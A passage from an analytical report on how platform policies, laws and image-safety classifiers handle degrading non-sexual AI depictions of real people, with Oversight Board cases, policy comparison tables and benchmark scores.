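Classifiers can still help to enforce such a rule. They could recognise that a picture is an altered image of a real person and move a report about it up the queue, or find further copies after the target has complained. Queue position matters because in all three of the 2026 cases described below, users reported the post but Meta's systems did not prioritise the reports for human review. A tester should therefore not count a picture in a report-dependent cell as a detection gap just because the classifier let it through. The tester should assess whether the whole system, including the people who handle reports, would have removed the picture once the target complained.

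### The campaigner who never gave fitness advice

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a news interview that someone altered with AI. In the real interview, a young Muslim woman spoke as a volunteer for a group that campaigns for better health education for women and girls from ethnic minorities. The interview was not about diet or exercise. In the altered video, she introduces herself as the holder of a new official health post, says she will show viewers how to stay in shape, exercises at a gym and elsewhere, and gives diet advice while eating junk food.

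The Facebook post had more than 5,000 views and over 50 comments, several of which ridiculed the woman's weight and hijab. A user reported it for bullying and then appealed, but no human reviewed the report or the appeal.

This is almost purely a case of invented ridiculous conduct, with no change to her body, comparison to an animal or insult attributed to her. The joke depends on the contrast between a health official and a woman eating junk food and, as with the larger Cyrus, on contempt for heavier women.

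After the Board took up the case, Meta defended leaving the video up. It found no "statements of inferiority about physical appearance". It accepted that putting exercise beside unhealthy food could be read as an implicit comment on the woman's looks, but said that no statement explicitly attacked her appearance. Meta also said that its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery did not apply, because the woman had not reported the post herself and because the rule covers changes to a person's looks, such as the face or body, not to what the person appears to be doing.

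That last reason makes the missing report almost irrelevant, because if the rule does not cover fabricated conduct, Meta would have had no ground to remove the video under that rule even if the woman had reported it the day it appeared. Meta's public account of the case, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), mentions only the limit on conduct, not the missing report.

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision. *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes the video as part of a viral series and says it "bullies a young Muslim woman by manipulating her likeness". According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*, the Board found that the video broke the policy on bullying and harassment. The Board treated it as part of a wider set of manipulated videos and photographs mocking the woman, some of which had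 tens of millions of views. It also warned that such material increasingly targets women who speak out in public.

The series affects the result because a reviewer who saw only this post, a silly video with a modest audience, could take it for a clumsy joke about health officials. The other posts show that it is part of a campaign against a volunteer. A classifier that scores posts one at a time lacks that context, as does a labeller who receives a single video from a test set.

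Kitson reports that the Board recommended broadening the definition of unwanted manipulated imagery so that it more clearly covers deepfakes that attribute false words or actions to private individuals. This would fill the gap left by Meta's reading. The change alone would not remove the need for a report, which the current policy still requires for manipulated imagery. Press accounts differ on the number of recommendations. Kitson counts 12 across this case and another decided the same day, while Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counts nine.

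Meta must comply with the order to remove the video, but it may decline the recommendations as long as it responds to them within 60 days. Meta said it would comply with the order within seven days and, where technically possible, act on identical content in the same context. That commitment may not cover the other videos in the series, which are not identical to this one.

Meta treated her as a private person. But its limited scope category includes people known for activism and people who became famous involuntarily, and Tier 3 doesn't protect adults in that category. On a literal reading, a woman could lose the right to complain about manipulated imagery because her abusers made her famous.

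### A public figure and a woman who might not exist

The other video in the September rulings shows a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) describes a realistic fake in which she welcomes refugees "even if they rape our women". The audio is slightly out of sync with her face. The caption on the album containing the video accused her, without evidence, of tax evasion, according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

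The councillor and another user both reported the video, but neither report reached a human reviewer. Her own report would not have decided the case, because the Board concluded that the bullying policy didn't require removal. As an elected official, she counts as a public figure and has less protection than a private individual. The Board's summary does not explain how a local councillor fits a definition that names only state and national officials. She may qualify through news coverage, but a tester who applied the definition strictly could easily have misclassified her as a private individual.

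The Board did order Meta to remove the video, but for hateful conduct toward refugees, not for the harm to the councillor. A majority read it as accusing refugees as a group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority thought that it targeted the councillor's supposed views and that political speech deserves a higher threshold for removal. A fake that showed her barking at voters would not have attacked refugees, and the ruling suggests that the bullying policy would not have covered it either.

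A majority also opposed removing the video as misinformation and said it should have carried a "High Risk AI" label. Such rules may offer nothing more to a politician depicted in a degrading way. A label corrects viewers' beliefs about whether the event happened, but the picture remains just as humiliating.

The June 2026 case concerned an eight-second Instagram video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user told the Board that the video impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video. It added that the video would have violated its ban on non-consensual intimate imagery if she had reported it.

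The Oversight Board ordered removal and found that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. It recommended that Meta treat sexualised AI impersonation as evidence that consent is missing, and let people name trusted friends or relatives who can report for them. Both proposals concern intimate imagery, so neither would help a woman degraded in a non-sexual way, such as by being shown in a pigsty, although Meta would have the same trouble telling whether she is a real person.

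The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues for the wider principle that using someone's likeness without consent is a harm whether or not the result is sexual. This would cover the pigsty example, but also the bald birthday picture and every flattering fake, as de Ruiter's right does. A platform that adopted the principle would therefore still have to decide which complaints to act on. The principle can replace the rule on degradation only if the platform removes every picture whose subject objects, including the many that politicians would object to.

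### What AI companies and other platforms prohibit

An AI company can't wait for a report, as Meta does, before applying its rules to a picture that its generator is still making. Its rules have to rely on the request, any uploaded photograph and the output. They also tend to be much shorter than Meta's and less specific about who counts as a target.

Some companies prohibit insults outright. The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI bars users from harassing, bullying or insulting others, with possible exceptions for artistic, educational and similar purposes. Read literally, the ban covers all five types of degradation for every identifiable person. It is too broad to be Google's full standard, since even a birthday caricature may be an insult, but Google publishes no tiers that would show which insults it allows. If a Google model makes a picture of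 a mayor as a pig, an outsider can't tell whether a safeguard failed or Google considers the picture acceptable humour.

Midjourney's community guidelines have included a line specifically against offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities and other public figures. Meta, by contrast, protects public figures such as politicians and singers less than private people, to allow public debate. Midjourney may differ because an image company worries more about news coverage of embarrassing pictures of famous people than about disputes between private people.

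Other rules depend on deception. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit harassment and defamation, and separately prohibit using a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. The likeness rule fits the mayor's fake kiss well but not an obvious cartoon of her in a trough, which a tester would have to argue is harassment. Google likewise prohibits impersonating someone, living or dead, to deceive.

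X's rules on synthetic and manipulated media have targeted posts that are likely to confuse people and cause serious harm, such as threats to public safety. The Cyrus fakes probably deceived some viewers about the singer's weight, but that is hard to describe as a threat to public safety.

TikTok's 2024 guidelines address the problem more directly. They prohibited misleading AI-generated media that falsely shows a public figure being degraded or harassed, and they barred AI likenesses of private adults made without permission. The rule for private adults is broader than anything in Meta's tiers because it requires neither degradation nor a change to the person's looks. The rule for public figures is narrower because the media has to show the degradation or harassment happening. It covers a fake of a minister on his knees while a crowd spits on him, but not clearly a fake of him dancing badly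 at a funeral, which may degrade him without showing anyone doing so.

YouTube relies mainly on people to request the removal of realistic synthetic videos that look or sound like them, which they have been able to do since 2024. It then considers, among other things, whether the person is identifiable, whether the video is disclosed as synthetic, whether it is parody or satire, and whether it shows a public figure engaging in sensitive behaviour such as crime. With some exceptions, the person shown has to make the request, so a classifier could find videos that might qualify but couldn't request their removal.

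The clearest rule on likeness at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and image generator, covers sexual content. The company's acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, as well as violations of privacy and the right of publicity. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to undress large numbers of women in photographs, X announced measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The announcement did not address degrading but non-sexual edits, such as putting a woman in a clown suit or a pigsty.

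The table below compares these rules for non-sexual pictures, using the dated versions above for companies other than Meta.

| Company and rule | Content | Protected people | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, bodily functions | Degradation or disgust toward someone shown urinating, vomiting, defecating or menstruating | Everyone | The post itself |
| Meta, comparisons | Likening to inferior animals, disease, filth or objects | Minors, private adults, limited scope public figures | The post itself, but minors who are public figures must be purposefully exposed to it |
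| Meta, manipulated imagery | Altered looks, and on Meta's reading not altered conduct | Private people, and minors who became famous involuntarily | A report from the target |
| Google | Harassment, bullying and insults | Anyone | The content itself |
| Midjourney | Offensive or inflammatory images | Celebrities and public figures | The content itself |
| OpenAI, likeness | Photorealistic image or voice | Anyone | No consent, and possible confusion about authenticity |
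| xAI | Violations of privacy or publicity rights | Anyone who holds such a right | Depends on the law that applies |
| TikTok, public figures | Scenes in which the person is degraded or harassed | Public figures | The media is misleading |
| TikTok, private adults | Any AI likeness | Private adults | No permission |
| YouTube | Realistic synthetic likeness | Anyone identifiable | A request, then a judgement by YouTube |
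| X | Synthetic or manipulated media | Anyone | Deception and likely serious harm |

A tester who reported a single recall figure for one set of pictures across all these companies would be mixing up several different rules. The pig picture of a private adult and the wet-trousers picture of a senator both count as prohibited for Meta. Neither counts under X's manipulated-media rule unless someone can show deception and serious harm.

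### The videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

OpenAI had to deal with degrading but non-sexual videos of real people soon after it released its Sora 2 video generator and the Sora app at the end of September 2025. At launch, the app blocked videos of living public figures unless they had opted in, but allowed videos of historical figures. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including one of him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech and another of him wrestling Malcolm X. King's daughter Bernice publicly asked people to stop.

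The two videos would fall under different parts of most policies. Depicting a Black civil rights leader making monkey noises is a racist insult, and a rule against hate could cover it. The wrestling match makes King look absurd but contains no slur or animal comparison, so a system built around hate, sex and violence would most likely treat it as two men in a staged fight.

In mid-October 2025, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate jointly announced that OpenAI had paused videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. They called some of the videos "disrespectful". OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Representatives of other dead people could ask for the same treatment.

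OpenAI blocked videos of King instead of writing a rule that defines disrespect. The block is easy to enforce because a system only has to recognise his name or face. It stops every degrading video in which the system recognises him, but it also stops a respectful reconstruction of a speech for a history lesson. This approach depends on an estate with the standing to make the request, which most dead people don't have.

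In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down. An arrangement covering one app's videos is of little use to an estate once people make such videos with other tools. The episode also suggests that blocked names can mislead testers. If a tester uses only King, the generator may refuse every prompt and appear to detect degradation well. Adding harmless prompts about him, and degrading prompts about someone less famous, would show whether the system is blocking the treatment or only the name.

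### What the law covers

Laws on intimate images exclude nearly everything in the labelling guide, including images of a fully clothed person covered in vomit. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours after notification to remove it. The Oversight Board also lists deadlines of 48 hours in the United Kingdom and 24 hours in India after a complaint about sexual content.

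The European Union's new ban has the same limit. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit and intimate content, such as apps that undress people in photographs. It applies from 2 December 2026. It would not cover an app that edits photographs of users' neighbours to make them look like pigs. The EU's AI Act separately requires disclosure of deepfakes, but a disclosed deepfake can still circulate.

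Laws on likeness cover more, and China's Civil Code comes closest to naming degradation. Article 1019 prohibits infringing a person's portrait rights by vilifying or defacing the image, or by using information technology to forge it. Because the image doesn't have to be a forgery, a crude alteration that fools nobody could still violate the article.

Germany's Art Copyright Act of 1907 generally requires a person's permission to publish their portrait, whatever the picture shows. The Act makes exceptions for figures of contemporary history, but not where publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown. Courts applying these rules have to weigh much the same facts about status and purpose that the labelling guide puts in separate columns.

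In 2025 Italy made it a crime to spread images, videos or voices falsified with AI without the person's consent, if they are likely to pass as genuine and they cause unjust harm. A realistic video of a teacher wetting himself in class could meet those conditions without any sexual content, but a drawing of the scene could not, because nobody would mistake it for a recording. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give people a right against realistic digital imitations of themselves, with an exception for satire.

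In the United States, the right of publicity varies by state and mainly restricts commercial use of a name or face. Cyrus might argue that accounts earning money from viral posts had used her likeness commercially, but the pictures don't advertise anything, and a court might well treat them as gossip. Defamation law requires a false statement of fact, and public figures must also prove the kind of fault that the Supreme Court required Falwell to prove. The mayor's fake kiss at least suggests a fact that someone could disprove, but it would be harder to identify one in a picture of her as a pig.

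## Comparing the rules with the categories classifiers use

Once testers know which pictures a company's rules prohibit, they can check whether the classifier has a category for them. This only requires reading the documentation, and it is worth doing before testing any pictures, because the score alone doesn't show whether the classifier lacks a category or has one but fails to detect the pictures that belong in it.

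The tester begins by copying the exact definition of every category, along with the date, the model version and the kinds of input the category accepts. The definitions are needed because categories with similar names can cover different content. For *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's researchers tested their image classifier on images from UnsafeBench, a public test set, which they relabelled under their own definitions. Although they used only the categories closest to their own, relabelling reduced the number of unsafe images for violence and dangerous content so much that they mainly reported how often each model did not flag harmless images.

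Next, the tester compares each of the five types of degradation with each definition, marks the type as covered, partly covered or absent, and records the wording that supports the mark. "Partly covered" means the definition includes the type only under an extra condition, such as a false claim or a target from a protected group.

For example, OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its moderation service, defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". A picture of a colleague with a pig's snout would be marked "absent" because the category accepts only text, and "language" also suggests words. "Any target" does include her, so the category could cover an insulting caption. The web page has no date, but OpenAI repeats the definition in a document from June 2026, which the tester can cite instead.

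A self-harm category might flag the image of an emaciated Miley Cyrus, but its definition has nothing to do with ridicule, so the tester should mark the altered body as absent and note the incidental catch separately. It also helps to have two people mark the definitions independently, because many of the marks depend on how they read one or two words.

### Whether harassment covers individuals

Text classifiers often protect individuals as well as groups. OpenAI counts hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, as harassment. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's earlier text classifier, defines harassment as "malicious, intimidating, bullying, or abusive content targeting another individual". This definition would cover most insults to the colleague.

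Google did not carry this category over to its image classifier, ShieldGemma 2. The *ShieldGemma model card* lists three categories for it: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence or gore. The classifier takes a written policy as input, so a developer could add a rule against bullying, but Google trained it only on those three categories and warns that it is highly sensitive to how a policy is worded.

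Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety models for developers, has no general category for harassment in its published list. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the word "harassment" appears only under sex crimes, with groping as the example. The hate category covers only protected characteristics such as race, religion and disability, as well as negative stereotypes. Meta says it used this list to train Llama Guard 3, and gives it as the template for prompting the current Llama Guard 4.

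Microsoft's wording is harder to interpret. Its hate category covers attacks on "a person or identity group" only if they are based on attributes that distinguish such groups. For images, the medium level includes insults and mocking aimed at "identity groups and others". The "others" might include a singer or a colleague, but Microsoft's examples are about avoiding groups socially and about eugenics. The category partly covers all five types if a tester reads "others" broadly, but it provides almost no coverage if the tester follows the examples.

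Researchers have written at least one definition that clearly covers individuals. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier and two datasets, each with its own list of categories. In the larger dataset, VisionHarm-T, the "Hate" class includes humiliation and images that show "mocking, threatening, or bullying an individual". This is the closest match to degrading depictions in any of these lists. The smaller dataset, VisionHarm-C, has no equivalent among its 15 categories. The nearest is "Negative Sign", which covers raised middle fingers and thumbs pointing down.

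A well-defined category may still have few training examples. Of the roughly 525,000 training images in VisionHarm-T, 3,255 are in the "Hate" class. That class also covers swastikas, Klan hoods and racist stereotypes.

### Whether the category accepts images

OpenAI's harassment category fails at this step because it covers only text, but the scores can hide this. An image sent without text should get a harassment score of 0, yet in OpenAI's sample output for a still from a war film, the score is about 0.001. The reliable evidence is a separate field that lists which inputs each score applies to, and that list is empty for harassment.

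A category missing from one service may exist in another, so the tester should record which product each definition comes from. For example, OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors accepts only text, but OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material.

Llama Guard 4 has a more serious limitation: it assesses an image together with the text of a prompt, and Meta states that it is not designed to classify images alone and does not support images made with generative AI. That excludes most of the fakes discussed so far, whatever categories the model uses. The colleague's photograph would be within its scope if someone edited it by hand, but not if they made the same picture with an image generator.

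ShieldGemma 2 has nearly the opposite design. It handles both real and generated images, but not images made harmful by the text written on them. This matters for mockery, which often combines an ordinary photograph with cruel text.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety can check an image alone or an image with its text, and the definitions differ. For images with text, the medium level of the hate category covers "insults, bullying, intimidation, de-humanization or derogation of individuals or groups". That would cover the image of the colleague with the pig's snout if the caption mocked her, but the definitions for images alone probably would not. Microsoft's examples for images with text are also closer to ordinary ridicule. In one, a harmless photograph of a person with Parkinson's disease appears with a joke about somebody repeatedly sending and cancelling friend requests. Microsoft says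 the combined check is available only in certain regions.

In another example, a photograph of a "nerdy" person has the caption "Runs suicides at basketball practice. Dies." (Suicides are a sprinting drill.) The caption ridicules him for being unfit, but Microsoft rates it as low-level violence. The same joke without the word "dies" might not belong in the violence category.

### Whether anything refers to real people

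Of the classifiers compared here, only Llama Guard has categories that depend on the person being real. Its defamation category covers "a real, living person", and its privacy category covers sensitive information about "private individuals". Microsoft has a control for depictions of public figures, but it is separate from the harm categories.

A category that covers "any target" includes real people even if its definition doesn't mention them. But it doesn't distinguish between a senator, a schoolchild and a cartoon character, so it isn't enough to enforce a policy like Meta's, which allows much harsher mockery of senators than of private adults.

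According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, 13 of the model's 14 categories are based on a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the other was added to cover abuse of code interpreters. MLCommons later used a revised list of 12 hazards for AILuminate, its safety benchmark, and that list has no separate harassment category either. A model could therefore get a good AILuminate grade without being tested on how it handles ridicule. The tester should copy AILuminate's own definitions, because Meta's may be different even for a category with the same name.

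| System | Does harassment cover individuals? | Does the category accept images? | Does any category refer to real people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moderation service | Yes, "any target" | No | No |
| Meta, Llama Guard 4 | No harassment category | The model accepts images with text, but not AI-generated ones | Yes, defamation and privacy |
| *ShieldGemma*, text model | Yes, "another individual" | No | No |
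| Google, ShieldGemma 2 | No harassment category | The model accepts images | No |
| Microsoft, image alone | Unclear, "identity groups and others" | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, image with text | Yes, "individuals or groups" | Yes, in some regions | No |
| MLCommons hazards | No harassment category | Depends on the test that uses them | Defamation, going by its name |

### The five types against the definitions

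OpenAI's image categories and ShieldGemma 2 include none of the five types, so any degrading picture they flag would be caught incidentally. The other systems offer more to compare. The table below uses the narrow reading of Microsoft's "others" and applies Llama Guard's definitions as if the model supported the picture.

| Type | Microsoft, image alone | Microsoft, image with text | Llama Guard |
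|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bodily-function humiliation | Absent | Partly: "derogation", if the text mocks the person | Partly: "verifiably false", if the fake looks real |
| 2. Altered body or face | Partly: "body size" is in the general definition but not in the image levels | Partly: "insults", if the text contains one | Partly: "verifiably false", if the fake looks real |
| 3. Likening to an animal or object | Absent | Covered: "de-humanization" of "individuals" | Absent, unless it attacks a protected characteristic |
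| 4. Staged scene of submission or disgrace | Partly: "force and coercion" against an individual, under violence | Partly: "intimidation" | Partly: "likely to injure the person's reputation" |
| 5. Invented ridiculous conduct | Absent | Partly: "derogation", if the text mocks the person | Partly: the conduct must be believable and damaging |

Some of these marks are debatable. Microsoft's general definition ties hate to group attributes, so a strict reader might mark the pig's snout as only partly covered even with a caption. But one of Microsoft's examples of low-severity hate in text is "I hate you! You are so stupid.", which mentions no group. The marks show only what the definitions cover, not how well the models apply them.

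The tester can then compare this table with the company's policy. Google's prohibited use policy bans insulting people, but none of ShieldGemma 2's categories covers insults. Meta prohibits likening a private adult to an inferior animal on Facebook, but Llama Guard has no equivalent category. These gaps affect developers who rely on the published models. They don't show that Google or Meta misses such pictures on its own services, because a company may use other classifiers there, as OpenAI does for its image generator.

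### Near matches that mislead

A defamation category fits some fakes of real people. Under Meta's definition for Llama Guard, the content must be "verifiably false" and likely to injure the person's reputation. The mayor's fake kiss meets both conditions, since she can deny that it happened and voters may think less of her.

The picture of the colleague with a pig's snout does not meet these criteria, because nobody is claiming that the colleague really has one. More absurd pictures generally fit the criteria less well because viewers are less likely to take them as fact, which is also why Falwell's libel claim failed. A genuine photograph of a man vomiting, posted to mock him, isn't covered either, because it shows something that really happened. A classifier also can't tell from a plausible picture whether the scene happened, so the criteria cover even the mayor's picture less reliably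 in practice than on paper.

When the target belongs to a protected group, a classifier's hate categories can make it seem better at detecting ridicule than it is. In the altered video of the young Muslim health campaigner, commenters ridiculed both her hijab and her weight. A classifier that read the comments might flag the ones about her hijab as religious hate. If the tester counted this as detecting ridicule, the score would not apply to the depiction of a larger Cyrus, because body size is not on Llama Guard's list of protected characteristics. Comparing similar posts about people with and without the protected characteristic would help to separate detection of hate from detection of ridicule.

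"Shocking" and "grotesque" categories mostly concern how a body looks. In the VisionHarm-C list, Xu and colleagues include "ugly scars", bodies damaged by accidents, and deformities under "Grotesque". A burn survivor's own portrait could match this definition, although nothing in it mocks her. If somebody added a clown's nose and a dunce's cap to the portrait, a classifier using this category might flag it because of the scars, but it would let through a similar edit of a woman without scars. The category can therefore miss mockery and wrongly flag images of disfigured people, who are already stared at a lot.

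The "Shocking" class in the same list is slightly more useful because it includes content "designed to provoke fear or disgust". An image of a politician covered in vomit could qualify. A medical textbook photograph could too, depending on how a labeller interprets "designed". Microsoft takes almost the opposite approach to scars, listing wounds, scars and surgical treatment as safe under violence. An edit that disfigured a singer's face might therefore match one company's list and be safe under another's, and neither definition mentions altering someone's face to ridicule them.

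Microsoft's violence category also includes "bullying" at the medium level for images. But its example is the use of force and coercion to dominate or intimidate someone, so it fits an image of a boy being held down in a playground better than an image in which classmates have put a boy's face on a donkey.

### Starting from real incidents

The comparison so far starts with categories and depends on how well the five types describe what people actually make. A complementary method is to start from real incidents and check which category, if any, would cover each one. This can reveal kinds of degradation that the five types leave out, and it exposes conditions in a definition that seem harmless but exclude real cases.

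Llama Guard's defamation category requires a living person, so it doesn't cover King in the AI-generated video of Martin Luther King Jr. wrestling Malcolm X. A tester who used only living people would never notice this gap. Microsoft lists kissing "without tongue and without nudity" as safe under its sexual category. That rule is sensible for kissing in general, but the only category that describes the picture of the mayor's kiss would therefore classify it as safe.

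The campaigner's video fits best in the "Hate" class of VisionHarm-T because it mocks an individual. Whether it fits Llama Guard's defamation category is less certain. The claim that she holds an official health post is verifiably false, but it doesn't obviously injure her reputation, because the damage comes from the junk food and the bad advice.

Testers can do this on a larger scale with collections of incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from a monitor run by the OECD and the rest from two other public databases. Each incident had to involve AI in a material way, affect at least one person under 18, and have enough detail to code.

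The researchers gave each incident up to three main codes: a harm to the individual child, a wider harm to society, and a "failure mode", the most immediate way the system or the people around it failed. For example, in 2023 students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The researchers coded the individual harm as sexualisation, the wider harm as toxic content, and the failure mode as malicious use. They classed the individual harm under dignity rather than psychology because it lay in how others saw the girls, which is close to Laing's account of humiliation.

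Two people coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. On a sample of 150, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By the usual convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

The largest category of individual harm was "Representation, Dignity and Social Identity", with 475 incidents. Sexualisation (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131) made up 94% of the category, although Jiao and colleagues suggest that it plausibly captures "humiliating synthetic representation", which sounds like the material at issue here. The codebook also has types for dehumanisation, stigmatisation and defamation, but none of the 1,331 incidents received any of those codes as its individual harm.

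Non-sexual degradation of children may be more common than the collection's count of zero suggests. Each incident could have only one code for individual harm, so a picture that was both sexual and dehumanising would probably count as sexual. The databases also rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, which favour dramatic events with legal consequences. A picture of a fourteen-year-old as a pig that circulates in a class group chat for a week is unlikely to appear in any of them. A tester therefore can't use this collection to estimate how common such pictures are.

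The study's title refers to a mismatch between how developers test models and how incidents happen. A technical failure of the model was the main failure mode in only 196 incidents, about 15%. Another 779 came from the way people deployed, governed or used the system in context, 297 from misuse, and 59 from the handling of private data. The researchers conclude that testing models is necessary but not enough to anticipate the harms most often documented for children.

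That is a different problem from a category gap, because the study did not check which benchmark category would cover each incident. A classifier may also have been able to prevent some incidents coded as "malicious use". The students in Almendralejo misused an app, but a filter in that app could have blocked their requests to undress their classmates, and the researchers recommend restrictions at the point of generation.

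The researchers have published their annotations, so someone could add the missing step. The best place to start would be the 28 dignity incidents that were neither sexualisation nor sexual exploitation, and 36 coded as emotional distress. A tester could read the original reports, pick out any that involve a degrading depiction, and look for a classifier category that covers each one. The 112 incidents with no code for individual harm might also be worth reading. Their reports gave too little information to assign a code, but fuller accounts may have appeared since.

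## What existing tests of image classifiers have found

A classifier may miss mockery even when its definition covers it. Researchers have tested image classifiers on thousands of pictures, and a few of their test sets have a category for harassment or humiliation. None of these categories requires the person to be identifiable, so the scores are only indirect evidence about degrading depictions of real people.

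### Harassment in UnsafeBench

In *UnsafeBench* (2024), Qu, Shen and colleagues compared eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated images. They took 11 categories from a 2022 content policy for DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. The policy defines harassment as "mocking, threatening, or bullying an individual", and Xu and colleagues later used the same words in the "Hate" class of VisionHarm-T.

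Five of the eight classifiers were older, and most of those were built for a narrow range of content. Judging by their documentation and training data, only two of the five covered harassment: Q16, which sorts images into morally positive and negative, and NSFW Detector, which mainly detects nudity and sex. The other three were vision-language models, which take an image and written instructions. Qu and colleagues assumed that these covered every category and put the category definitions in the prompts.

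The F1 scores below combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 (twice their product divided by their sum). The last row, calculated from the published image counts, shows the score a program would get by flagging every image.

| Classifier | Harassment | Sexual | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.475 | Not covered | 0.648 |
| NSFW Detector | 0.449 | 0.738 | Not covered |
| LLaVA | 0.189 | 0.780 | 0.550 |
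| InstructBLIP | 0.368 | 0.777 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4V | 0.681 | 0.847 | 0.738 |
| Flagging everything | 0.366 | 0.786 | 0.594 |

Harassment appears much harder to detect than sexual content, and Qu and colleagues list it among the categories that need improvement, but much of the difference could come from the mix of images. About 65% of the images in the sexual category are unsafe, compared with 22% (209 of 933) in the harassment category. When few images are unsafe, a modest false positive rate produces enough false alarms to lower precision, and therefore F1.

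A classifier with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate in both categories would score 0.84 on sexual content and 0.64 on harassment, close to GPT-4V's actual scores. GPT-4V's lower score on harassment therefore doesn't show that it missed a larger share of harassing images than of sexual ones. LLaVA and InstructBLIP were of little use for detecting harassment, since flagging every image would have scored about as well or better.

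A bigger problem for this report is that many of the harassment images probably show harassment taking place without themselves harassing anyone. Qu and colleagues found the images with keyword searches, and a language model supplied some of the keywords, including "street harassment" and "being stalked". Such searches could return, for example, a stock photograph of a man looming over a colleague's desk. The Miley Cyrus fakes ridicule her without showing anyone being ridiculed, so a classifier that is good at recognising stock photographs of bullying could still miss them.

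Qu and colleagues used an image generator to repaint realistic sexual and violent photographs, which older classifiers had flagged correctly, as oil paintings. The classifiers generally recognised fewer of the images as the painted style got stronger. The experiment used only 17 original photographs, but if the same pattern holds for ridicule, a test made up entirely of photorealistic fakes would overstate recall on caricatures.

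GPT-4V dates from 2023, and current vision-language models are much more capable, so its score is mainly useful as a historical baseline. Qu and colleagues also trained their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, on their images. They could check it against outside datasets for only some categories because labelled images for the rest were scarce, and none of those datasets was specifically about harassment.

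### Newer guardrails

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant score from that year in *T2ISafety*, which treats humiliation as a category separate from hate and violence. They trained a vision-language model, ImageGuard, on most of a set of 68,000 labelled images. Its F1 score was 0.469 on humiliation, the lowest of its 12 scores, compared with 0.930 on sexual content and 0.737 on violence. Training did improve the humiliation score, which was 0 for the underlying model.

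ImageGuard's humiliation score of 0.469 probably understates how many humiliating pictures it would stop, because the model also had to name the right category. If it flagged a picture of a man forced to kneel as violence, the test would count an error under humiliation, even though a platform would still block the picture. The test set also had only about 500 images across all six categories of toxic content, so the humiliation score may depend on a few dozen pictures.

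T2ISafety has a separate category for public figures, on which ImageGuard scored 0.875. That score does not measure how well ImageGuard handles degrading images of real people, because annotators gave each image only its predominant category. They could label a picture of a politician covered in vomit as humiliation, disturbing content or public figures, but not as more than one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that deepfakes "remain underexplored" in their work.

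The researchers also used ImageGuard to evaluate image generators. With prompts from the humiliation category, it rated 53% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, as safe. After they applied MACE, a method for removing unwanted concepts from a model, it rated 83% as safe. Since ImageGuard is weakest on humiliation, a tester should check a sample of those images by hand before relying on either figure.

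LlavaGuard, a family of classifiers that take a written policy as input, has a category called "Hate, Humiliation, Harassment". In the default policy that Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) published in *LlavaGuard*, this category covers only content that demeans people based on sensitive characteristics such as race, religion or disability, so it would not cover the image of the colleague with the pig's snout.

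Helff and colleagues compared LlavaGuard with other systems on their own test images, which cover nine categories.

| System | Recall over all nine categories |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, larger model | 91% |
| ImageGuard | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Under 1% |

These figures are weak evidence about ridicule, because they combine it with weapons, nudity, animal cruelty and disasters. Some of the misses also reflect gaps in what the classifiers were designed to cover. OpenAI's service has no image category for harassment, for example, and Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations about images, not images alone. The only result specific to humiliation is ImageGuard's particularly low recall in the category that includes it. This is consistent with ImageGuard's low score on its own test set, though the two categories have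 different definitions.

LlavaGuard's 91% also benefits from training and test images that come from the same collection and follow the same labelling rules. When Li and colleagues tested a version of LlavaGuard on their toxic images, it scored an F1 of 0.400, against 0.779 for ImageGuard. They observe that classifiers tend to do best on their own developers' test sets. A high published score may therefore not carry over to degrading depictions, even if the classifier has a category that seems to cover them.

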